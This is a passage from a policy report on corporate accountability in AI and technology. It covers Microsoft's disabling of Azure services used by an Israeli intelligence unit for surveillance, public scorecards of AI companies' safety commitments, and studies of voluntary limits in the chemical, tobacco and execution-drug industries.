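
*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the business and human rights research group IHRB, gives a more convincing reason: "those who knew most told the least". Microsoft staff in Israel may have hidden what they knew when headquarters questioned them. Microsoft hasn't confirmed this, though its later actions suggest it took the possibility seriously.

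### The second review and the shutdown

*The Guardian* and its partners relied on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on leaked Microsoft documents. Their allegations were much more precise than the earlier ones. Nine days after they published, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants.

Covington used Microsoft's own business records, which Smith described as including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and never opened the ministry's files. The records showed that the ministry had been using Azure storage in the Netherlands, along with AI services, which supported parts of the newspaper's account. They are hard to reconcile with the Israeli military's statement to +972 Magazine in August that Microsoft was not helping it store or process data and never had.

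On 25 September 2025 Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that it had used them in compliance with the terms.

By then the unit had apparently moved the calls. It transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first reports, according to sources in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carried *The Guardian*'s follow-up. Microsoft took about seven weeks to establish the facts.

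Microsoft's summary mentions the reported plan to move the data to a competing cloud, but nobody has publicly confirmed where the data ended up. The unit probably replaced Microsoft's service, but it may also have lost time, money or some of its ability to search the calls.

### What the critics wanted

Hossam Nasr, one of more than a dozen Microsoft employees who were fired or arrested after protests, called the shutdown a "significant and unprecedented win". He also pointed out that Microsoft had disabled a few services for one unit and left most of its contract with the military in place. The military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. When the Associated Press asked how Microsoft would stop it from moving the surveillance to one of those, the company wouldn't answer.

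Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the decision but asked Microsoft to investigate all its contracts with Israel. In August 2026, campaign organisers were still demanding that Microsoft cut its ties with the Israeli military, as KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported.

Some of these demands go beyond Microsoft's rule, which forbids mass surveillance of civilians but not sales to an army at war, so Microsoft can sell Word to the Israeli military without breaking it. Translation is harder to defend, because Microsoft still lists AI translation among the services it provides to the ministry, and the Associated Press had reported that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls. Without looking at the content, Microsoft can't easily tell whether a subscription is being used to translate calls like these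 or equipment manuals.

### Customer privacy

Microsoft says it doesn't open customers' content in this type of investigation because it protects their privacy. Smith presented privacy as a principle equal to the ban on mass surveillance, and said it has business value because customers need to trust the service.

This argument is serious because a hospital or newspaper would have good reason to leave a cloud company that searched its files after a complaint. A company used to searching customers' files would also find it harder to refuse a government that demanded the same access. But here the policy protected an intelligence agency's privacy while the agency stored the private calls of millions of people who had no contract with Microsoft and no way to complain.

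Privacy doesn't explain the first failure either. The evidence in the second review came from Microsoft's own records, which the company could have searched months earlier. Without listening to any calls, Microsoft could have noticed that an intelligence unit was storing enormous amounts of data abroad, and asked why. It could also write a right of inspection into contracts with its most sensitive customers, perhaps with an auditor both sides accept. Some agencies would refuse to sign, but Microsoft would at least learn this before the sale.

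### Departures and new rules

Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left the company in May 2026, and several managers from the subsidiary's governance division reportedly left too. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites the Israeli newspaper Globes, which reported that Microsoft had examined whether the subsidiary was open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. Microsoft France temporarily took over management of the Israeli business.

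Microsoft declared the inquiry complete on 4 June 2026. Its factual findings had not changed since September, and its summary didn't mention the departures. Microsoft announced work in five areas:

- stricter human rights checks before it signs national security contracts;
- closer oversight of employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments;
- periodic reviews of its policies when a project or the political situation changes;
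- more guidance for employees on what the rules mean in practice;
- new ways to report concerns, including an anonymous channel called Trusted Technology Review.

The second of these may matter most. An employee with an Israeli clearance may be legally barred from telling colleagues in the United States what a customer is doing. If so, training won't help. The first adds to Microsoft's existing review of sensitive uses, and the third addresses how much a project can change after approval. None of the five lets Microsoft inspect a customer's content, and Microsoft hasn't committed to checking the ministry's other subscriptions.

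The reporting channel is a reasonable response to how the story came out. IHRB is only partly right that outside journalism, rather than internal criticism or whistleblowing, triggered Microsoft's action, because the journalists had Microsoft sources and internal documents. Some employees evidently knew enough to act and went to a newspaper instead of their managers. It is doubtful that they will trust an internal channel after the company has fired protesters.

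### What the rule cost Microsoft

Microsoft enforced a general rule against an important customer, which few technology companies have done. In 2023 it had expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Enforcing the rule cost Microsoft fairly little, though, because its revenue is about $280 billion a year, and even $900 million over five years would be less than a tenth of one percent of its revenue for that period.

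Microsoft also had reasons to act beyond the rule itself. Employees were protesting, and 60 investors had demanded a review of how the company monitors customers who misuse its AI. Storing the calls in the Netherlands exposed Microsoft to European law, which IHRB says alarmed the company. Officials at Israel's justice ministry had warned in 2022 that foreign human rights laws might lead to orders to cut off such services. Microsoft might have taken longer to act against a customer whose data stayed in its own country.

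Berger warned soon after the shutdown that security agencies might avoid private suppliers, particularly foreign ones, if companies regularly cut them off. Globes reports that Israel's defence ministry wants to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026, and that military units have already moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. Both companies agreed to build data centres in Israel under a government programme called Nimbus, which was meant to keep official data out of foreign regulators' reach.

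## Public scorecards of whether AI companies keep their promises

Companies choose what to publish about their own reviews and account bans, so several outside groups have tried to grade the companies. Most of the promises these groups check are about safety testing and disclosure, and few are about refusing a particular customer. Unlike a case history, though, the scorecards compare many companies by the same rules.

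### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulation covered the same issues.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 companies had done to keep their promises. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the promises' own wording, and gave a company one point for each indicator it met, which made 480 scores across the 16 companies.

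| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack their own models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-generated images and audio | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly what models can and can't do | 7 | 64% |
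| Study risks to society and protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
| Use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer | 3 | 35% |

Two of the researchers separately scored every company. They used only documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

A company's overall score is the share of the 30 indicators it met. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 indicators (83%), while Apple met four (13%). A table in the longer version of the paper instead gives the eight promises equal weight, which raises OpenAI's score to 85%.

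Different versions of the paper give the average score for all companies as 52%, 53% or 54%. Wang and colleagues report 53% in the results of the conference version, and this is the best figure because the points in their full table of scores add up to 256 out of 480.

The companies did worst at protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. That count is slightly uncertain because the text includes Palantir among the 11, while the table gives it all three points. If the table is correct, ten companies scored zero and the average score was 23% rather than 17%.

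The 92% for recognising AI-generated content is misleading for another reason. Companies that don't make image or audio models got those points automatically. Cohere, which makes text models, would fall from 43% to 35% if its four automatic points didn't count.

### Using disclosure to judge conduct

The study's main weakness is that it measures what companies disclose. Google, for example, scored zero on whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, because the researchers found no public document describing one. A company with Google's security experience very likely had such a programme. Only one of the eight promises was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing anything about them.

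Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it is reasonable to expect public evidence, because the companies made the promises publicly and have said they support transparency. They add that the method treats companies equally, since each controls its own score by deciding what to publish. They accept that describing security in full could help thieves, but at least one company had met each security indicator, so the others could probably say more without much risk.

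This is a good reason to grade companies on transparency, but a weaker reason to conclude that a company with a low score broke its word. Many readers will draw that conclusion from the paper's title.

A company can also score points for things it would have done anyway. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which any company selling a model has a reason to do. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight about 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, much of the first group's score reflects what those companies were already doing before they signed.

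Vague wording made the scoring harder. For example, the companies promised to "protect children" without saying how. The researchers credited any reasonable step, even if the company was doing something else that worked against it. They gave Meta the point for child protection because it worked with two child protection organisations, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

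Some companies claimed more than the researchers accepted. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but didn't say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

Companies have rarely responded directly to the people who grade them. Meta did in 2024, when Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Meta didn't appear to test whether its models could copy themselves. A spokesperson replied that Meta tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be considered a precursor to self-replication. That is a fair point about risk, but Meta had promised to give significant attention to self-replication itself.

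Wang and colleagues recommend that companies state in future promises what would count as keeping them, and report on their progress, perhaps after six months. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matches each of the company's promises to what it has done. The page is Anthropic's own account, but it gives critics specific claims to check.

### The Seoul promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks and decide in advance which risks would be intolerable. Four more companies joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the most extreme cases. That commitment is much closer to a red line than anything in the White House promises.

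The simplest check is whether each company published a framework. The frameworks were due by a summit in Paris in February 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that 12 of the 20 companies had published one by December 2025. The eight that hadn't included France's Mistral and all three Chinese signatories. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance.

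This check involves little judgment, but a strong framework and an empty one get the same result. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to grade quality as well. In a tracker published soon after the deadline, it found that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had fallen short of at least part of what they promised, according to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release carried in Journal of Cyber Policy. The group designed its own grading scheme, and because it graded the companies so early, its results are now useful mainly as a baseline.

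Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research non-profit, made the most detailed assessment of the 12 published frameworks. They adapted their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median score was 18%.

These scores look very poor, partly because the researchers compared a new field with industries that have had decades to improve. They also calculated that a company matching the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. That comparison is fairer, since at least one AI company had already made each of those commitments.

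Companies scored worst on defining how much risk they would accept, with every company below 25%. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. This part matters most for a promise to stop, because it is hard to show that a company has exceeded a limit it hasn't defined.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes a broader scorecard twice a year. The latest edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It covers some things the companies never promised, such as whether they protect whistleblowers and how well their models do on safety tests.

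The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, press reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then averaged the six areas, counting a C as 2.0 and a B as 3.0.

Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral lowest with 0.33, an F. The highest grade for planning how to control much more powerful AI was a D+. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the C+ cutoff, so the change in grade may mean very little.

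The institute chose the indicators, and a few favour companies that cooperate with it. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A company might reject that statement and still keep all its promises.

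The institute also picked the reviewers. They are well qualified, but several are known for warning about AI's risks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has done so for years, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal initiated a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk. Reviewers less worried about these risks might have given higher grades. Individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much the seven reviewers disagreed.

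Five of the nine companies completed the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't, though xAI had answered for earlier editions. They may have been protesting, or perhaps nobody at those companies thought the survey was worth the time. The institute admits that it often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything lasting.

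### Where the scorecards agree and disagree

| Company | White House score, 2024 evidence | Seoul framework by December 2025 | Index grade for safety framework, 2026 | Index overall grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | C+ | C |
| Google | 77% | Published | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | Published | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Did not sign | Not published | D- | D- |
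| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Did not sign | D- | D- |
| xAI | Did not sign | Published | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | F | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not published | F | F |

Both the White House study and the Index rank Anthropic and OpenAI above Google, and Google above Meta. Some of this agreement probably reflects real differences in how much safety work the companies do. But the graders also read many of the same documents, and a company with a large policy staff produces more of them. The Index also takes its criteria for safety frameworks and some of its evidence from SaferAI, so it isn't an independent check on Stelling and colleagues.

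The White House study ranks OpenAI one point ahead of Anthropic, while the Index ranks Anthropic higher. In the White House study, Anthropic lost three points on one promise because the researchers found no evidence that it supported work on problems such as climate change, trained students and workers, or helped citizens understand AI. Without that promise, Anthropic would have 24 points out of 27 (89%) and OpenAI 23 (85%). A one-point gap in either direction doesn't mean much, since the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of all the scores.

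The two scorecards disagree more sharply about Meta's protection of children. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the White House point for this because it had taken a helpful step. The Index reviewers could weigh that step against the harm, and one called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury verdict against it. The Index's approach is more useful to a parent, but its results depend much more on who the reviewers are.

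Graders have also disagreed about OpenAI's rewards for people who report flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who rated AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that OpenAI's scheme excluded flaws in the company's models, which the promise was supposed to cover. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for this promise. They used evidence from up to five months later, so OpenAI may have improved its scheme by then. They may also have graded more leniently. Stein-Perlman thought the promise was worded so loosely that even a scheme with many exclusions arguably complied.

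The Seoul results show most clearly that counting documents can mislead. xAI published the framework it had promised but still failed the Index overall, partly because it had no procedure linking dangerous test results to the decision to release a model. Z.ai published no framework and did slightly better, though the institute attributes its rating largely to Chinese regulation. Neither Alibaba Cloud nor Mistral has a safety framework, but Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul promises, got a better grade in that category than Mistral, which did sign. The reviewers gave Alibaba some credit for its dedicated safety teams.

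### Promises that became expensive

None of the scorecards measures what a company did when keeping a promise would hurt its business. METR checks whether a document exists, Stelling and colleagues rate its contents, and Wang and colleagues look for published evidence of good practice. The Index comes closest because its reviewers considered military contracts and the weakened pledges to pause, but they combined these with everything else. A company that gave up a large contract to keep one promise and quietly dropped another could therefore get the same C as a company that had never faced a hard choice.

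Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI all three points for red-teaming. Yet Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, in a single week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI promised to test its models and did. A grader who wanted to find out whether the promise constrained the company would need to know whether a bad result would have delayed the launch, and how much money the delay would have cost. Companies don't publish this, so most of the points on these scorecards went to promises that were still untested.

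## Measured results of voluntary limits in other industries

Companies in other industries have set limits on themselves for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. The best studies have a comparison group, such as firms that never signed a code or customers who already shopped elsewhere. Without one, researchers can easily credit a promise with a change that would have happened anyway. For example, the American chemical industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half between 1987 and 1996 and adopted a voluntary code during those years, but companies outside the code were cutting their emissions too.

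### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Members set their own targets, so a company could in theory meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Chief executives signed a self-assessment each year. The association threatened to expel companies that persistently ignored the code but expelled none in the programme's first decade.

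*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the code with data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. American law requires such plants to report their toxic chemical releases every year. The sample included 130 member firms of the association in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants.

Some chemicals can do far more harm per pound than others, so King and Lenox weighted each by its toxicity. They based the weights on the amount at which an accidental spill counts as an emergency. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

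Members polluted more than non-members of similar size in the same business, and in the main analysis they also improved more slowly. A stricter analysis, which controlled for permanent differences between firms, found no significant effect in either direction, but it relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Neither analysis showed evidence that the code reduced members' pollution.

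King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties, which let a dirty firm join, look as responsible as the other members and change very little. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The data support only part of this explanation. Most members already belonged to the association when it adopted the code, and King and Lenox found no rush of dirty firms to join afterwards. The code seems to have protected poor performers that were already members more than it attracted new ones.

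The programme did help the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after the programme began, an accident at one company did less harm to the others.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticised the data in King and Lenox's earlier study, which had estimated some plants' size from a production figure that plants reported so inconsistently that a 20% fall in output could appear as 0.8, 8 or 80. To separate the programme's effect from differences in the kind of firm that joins, they also looked at pressures on a firm's other plants. If local politics in New Jersey pushed Dow Chemical towards joining, for example, its Louisiana plant would join too, for reasons unrelated to that plant's emissions. They found no reduction in pollution from membership for a plant of a given size. In some versions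 of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7–9%, and they later put the increase in toxicity-weighted pollution at about 16%.

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A second method gave an estimate less than a quarter as large, which was still worth $180 million a year in avoided losses.

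A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while most of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours. If so, AI companies should be better at keeping limits that protect themselves than limits that protect others. A developer suffers when its model leaks customers' data, but loses little when its model helps police track protesters.

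### Outside certification

In 1988, 87% of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, went beyond what the law required, but by 2002 only 25% did, according to Quality Digest. Few outsiders recognised or supported the programme, and some wanted independent oversight. From 2005 the industry's trade association required every member to be certified by an outside auditor.

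Critics of self-regulation usually ask for this reform, third-party certification, but it made no measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect.

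Certification may have had an effect too small for these results to detect, especially since the law had left less for a voluntary code to change. But the auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing pollution, not whether it polluted less. An AI company could pass a similar audit by showing that it reviews every sensitive sale, even if it approves all of them.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where a regulator backed a similar body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied both industries, credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. His evidence is a case study without a comparison group. Nuclear power was also unusual in having few operators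 and regulation that limited competition between them, so no operator could gain much by cheating.

### Promises to a regulator

The Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives the penalty when a company finds its own violation, reports it, fixes it and commits to policing itself. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines which industrial facilities kept that commitment, using data from 1993 to 2003 on plants covered by the Clean Air Act.

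Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. A company that promises under threat may only want the threat to go away, whereas frequent inspections give every company a continuing reason to comply. Facilities with a bad record were also significantly less likely to keep their word. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

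A companion study, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to policing themselves went on to have fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, but only if they had clean records. Regulators also inspected the facilities that had committed less often afterwards. That is a sensible use of inspectors' time if the facilities are trustworthy, but it is risky if the agency can't tell which ones are, because close attention from regulators is part of what makes facilities keep their promises.

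Nobody inspects AI companies in this way to check that they follow their own use restrictions. California has no team of inspectors visiting AI labs, even for the catastrophic risks its law covers. A promise about surveillance customers is therefore not backed by inspection, the condition that mattered most in Short and Toffel's data.

### CVS stops selling cigarettes

On 3 September 2014 CVS, an American pharmacy chain, stopped selling tobacco in its more than 7,800 stores. It was trying to become a health care company and had just renamed itself CVS Health, so cigarettes no longer suited its strategy. Fortune (2015) reported that CVS blamed the ban for an 8% drop in quarterly same-store sales, but the company kept the ban in place.

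Researchers can measure the chance that a refused customer goes elsewhere for cigarettes. The earlier example of a contract worth 100 used an invented figure of 90% for this chance. Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, used records from a panel of households that scan everything they buy. They divided 8,952 households by where they had bought cigarettes that summer and counted how many then went six months without buying any.

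| Where the household bought cigarettes | Households | Likelihood of stopping, compared with the last group |
|---|---|---|
| Only at CVS | 185 | 38% higher |
| At CVS and elsewhere | 453 | No significant difference |
| Only elsewhere | 8,314 | – |

The second row is the most relevant to substitution. Customers who already used another shop apparently bought their cigarettes there. The ban affected people who had bought cigarettes only at CVS, but most of them probably kept buying too, since only about 4% stopped in an average month. There were so few of these households that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 81%.

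Polinski and colleagues also compared 13 states where CVS had at least 15% of the retail market with three states where it had no stores. Smokers in the 13 states bought about five fewer packs each over the next eight months, or 95 million packs in total. They put this at 1% of sales, but that doesn't fit their other numbers, because five packs would be 1% only if the average smoker bought more than two packs a day. For someone who smokes one pack a day, it would be about 2%.

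All the researchers worked for CVS at the time. When the company removed the cigarettes, it also ran a large campaign to help people quit, which may have contributed to the result. The three comparison states were Colorado, Oregon and Washington, where smoking may have been changing for other reasons. But in HuffPost's *CVS Decision To Stop Selling Cigarettes Changed Customers' Lives*, Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who wasn't involved, called the study "very strong evidence" of an effect.

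*Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (2020), a later study based on a government phone survey, points to a smaller effect. Attempts to quit rose by about 2% in counties with many CVS stores, compared with counties that had none. The study found no effect in rural areas and no change in how many smokers smoked every day. Together, the evidence suggests that CVS's refusal to sell tobacco reduced smoking slightly, and that most of its tobacco customers bought it elsewhere.

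Even if every legal seller refuses to sell a product, the refusal may not achieve much if there is an illegal market. South Africa banned tobacco sales for five months in 2020, and *When Cigarette Sales Suddenly Become Illegal* (van der Zee, Filby and van Walbeek, 2022) reports that most of the smokers surveyed kept smoking.

### Drug makers refuse to supply executions

American states that execute people by lethal injection have mostly used ordinary hospital drugs, such as sedatives and muscle relaxants. The manufacturers couldn't withdraw these drugs without harming patients, so they tried to control who bought them. In 2011 the Danish company Lundbeck began supplying one of them, pentobarbital, only to buyers who agreed not to pass it on to prisons.

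In 2016, Pfizer similarly restricted sales of seven drugs to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct purchasers, and said it would check that they complied. Buyers had to agree that they would "not resell these products to correctional institutions for use in lethal injections", according to the statement quoted in Prison Legal News' *Pfizer Deals Blow to Lethal Injections*. Government buyers also had to certify that the drugs were for patients. A prison system that wanted the drugs for executions would have to deceive a supplier or find a distributor willing to risk its relationship with Pfizer.

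*Pfizer blocks the use of its drugs in executions* (Anchorage Daily News, 2016) reported that more than 20 companies had already restricted the use of their drugs in executions, and that Pfizer's decision to do so closed the last open-market source. By then, all 25 manufacturers with federal approval to make potential execution drugs opposed their use in executions, according to *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (Dyer, 2016).

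The refusals cost the drug makers almost nothing. California estimated that the drugs for one execution cost about $4,193, according to BioSpace's *Pfizer Joins 24 Other Companies in Blocking Use of 7 Drugs*. At that price, the 20 executions in the United States in 2016 would have brought the whole industry less than $100,000. The refusals therefore don't show whether the companies would keep a limit that cost them a lot of money, though these limits affected the customer much more than CVS's expensive limit did.

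Some states postponed executions for months or years because they couldn't get the drugs, BioPharma Dive reported. Others looked for new suppliers, including compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and don't need the same federal approval. California discussed paying an initial $500,000 for 200 grams of one drug from a company that insisted on secrecy. The Death Penalty Information Center, which tracks executions, noted in 2016 that some states had turned to illegal sources. The Food and Drug Administration blocked many of those states from importing execution drugs.

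States also approved fallback methods that didn't require the drugs. By 2016, these included firing squads in Utah, nitrogen gas in Oklahoma and the electric chair in Tennessee, according to the Associated Press's *Pfizer says it's blocking use of drugs for lethal injections* (2016). Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen in January 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in March 2025. The United States executed more than 40 people in 2025, over twice as many as in 2016.

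It is hard to estimate how many executions the refusals prevented in the meantime, because every state faced the same shortage, leaving no comparison group, and because executions had been declining since about 2000 for other reasons, including fewer death sentences. The refusals did delay executions, but the states that most wanted to carry them out eventually found a way to do so.

### How AI compares

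| | Suppliers | Can the buyer copy the product? | Can outsiders see the use? | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical emissions | About 1,500 firms | Doesn't apply | Yes, from reports the law requires | Enforced the law but not the code |
| Self-policing under the Clean Air Act | Many industrial firms | Doesn't apply | Partly, through inspections and reports | Inspected and fined |
| Cigarettes | Shops almost everywhere | No | Partly, from sales data | Allowed sales to adults |
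| Execution drugs | 25 approved manufacturers | Only in small batches, through compounding pharmacies | Yes, though states hide their suppliers | Blocked illegal imports |
| AI models | A few leading developers and many others close behind | Yes, if the weights are available | Seldom, especially in military and intelligence work | Covers some catastrophic risks and banned uses |

A government that wants the best model can get it from only a few developers, so in that respect AI resembles execution drugs more than cigarettes. A refusal by all the leading developers might cause substantial delay. They would have to organise it carefully, because American competition law restricts agreements between rivals not to serve a customer. The drug makers adopted their rules one at a time over several years.

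But many customers don't need the best model. An agency that wants to transcribe phone calls or search camera footage can often use a slightly older one. A business that already buys from two developers can switch to the other if one refuses, just as smokers who shopped at CVS and elsewhere could buy cigarettes at other stores when CVS stopped selling them.

A bigger difference is that AI models are easier to copy than drugs. An execution uses up the drug, and unused stock expires, so a prison has to keep buying from its suppliers. A customer using a model on the developer's servers also needs continued access, but an agency that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it without going back to the developer.

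The drug makers could also more easily find out when a customer crossed their limit. Executions are public events, and states often named the drugs in their official procedures, so a manufacturer could learn of a breach from the news. Microsoft also learned about Unit 8200's recordings from the news, but only because insiders talked to reporters.

Pharmaceutical wholesalers already need licences and keep records of where their products go, so Pfizer could add a condition to an existing system of control. AI resellers may not help in the same way, because cloud platforms often can't tell who is using the models they resell.

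The states took years to replace a supplier that refused to sell to them, partly because they had to pass laws and defend new methods in court. But Unit 8200 apparently began moving its recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days.

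## Google's weapons pledge and the sellers of face recognition

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, deleted the promise in 2025, and in 2026 agreed to let the American military use its models for any lawful purpose. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited their sales of face recognition in 2020. Those limits have mostly lasted, and they cost the companies much less than Google's promise cost Google.

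### A condition in the sale of DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders reportedly sold on the condition that Google would never use their technology for military purposes, but neither company has published the contract. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, quotes an interview in which a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, about the condition. Hassabis did not dispute it, and answered that the world had become more dangerous and that Google needed to work with governments.

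Hassabis had also tried to get DeepMind a partly independent legal structure, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused. Hassabis later told a biographer that "it's not realistic to create bright-line principles years in advance", because the people writing them will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. That is a fair point about a contract from 2014, before anyone was selling chatbots to armies. His alternative was to earn trust inside Google and help decide each case as it came up, which only works if he is willing to object and the company listens.

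In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of the staff, signed a letter urging Google to give up its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. Google has clearly dropped the condition, though outsiders don't know when, or whether anyone formally cancelled it.

### Project Maven and the list of 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of Google employees signed a petition against it in April 2018 and dozens resigned the following month. Fortune (2018) described a wider petition by tech workers that also named Amazon, IBM and Microsoft. At the start of June, Google told its staff it would not renew its Maven contract.

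The contract was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, but leaked emails showed that Google's sales staff expected it to grow to as much as $250 million a year. The Pentagon soon replaced Google with Palantir, a data analysis company that works closely with the military. By 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract was about $1.3 billion.

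Days after giving up Maven, Google published seven AI principles and a list of four kinds of application it would not pursue. It ruled out weapons and other technology whose main purpose or use is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It also ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm and technology whose purpose goes against international law and human rights. Google said it would still work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue.

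Kelleher pointed out that Google didn't say which weapons have injury as their principal purpose, or whose norms count. The list might even have allowed Maven. Software that labels vehicles in a video doesn't injure anyone, and whether it "directly facilitates" injury depends on what the military does with the labels.

### Two large cloud contracts

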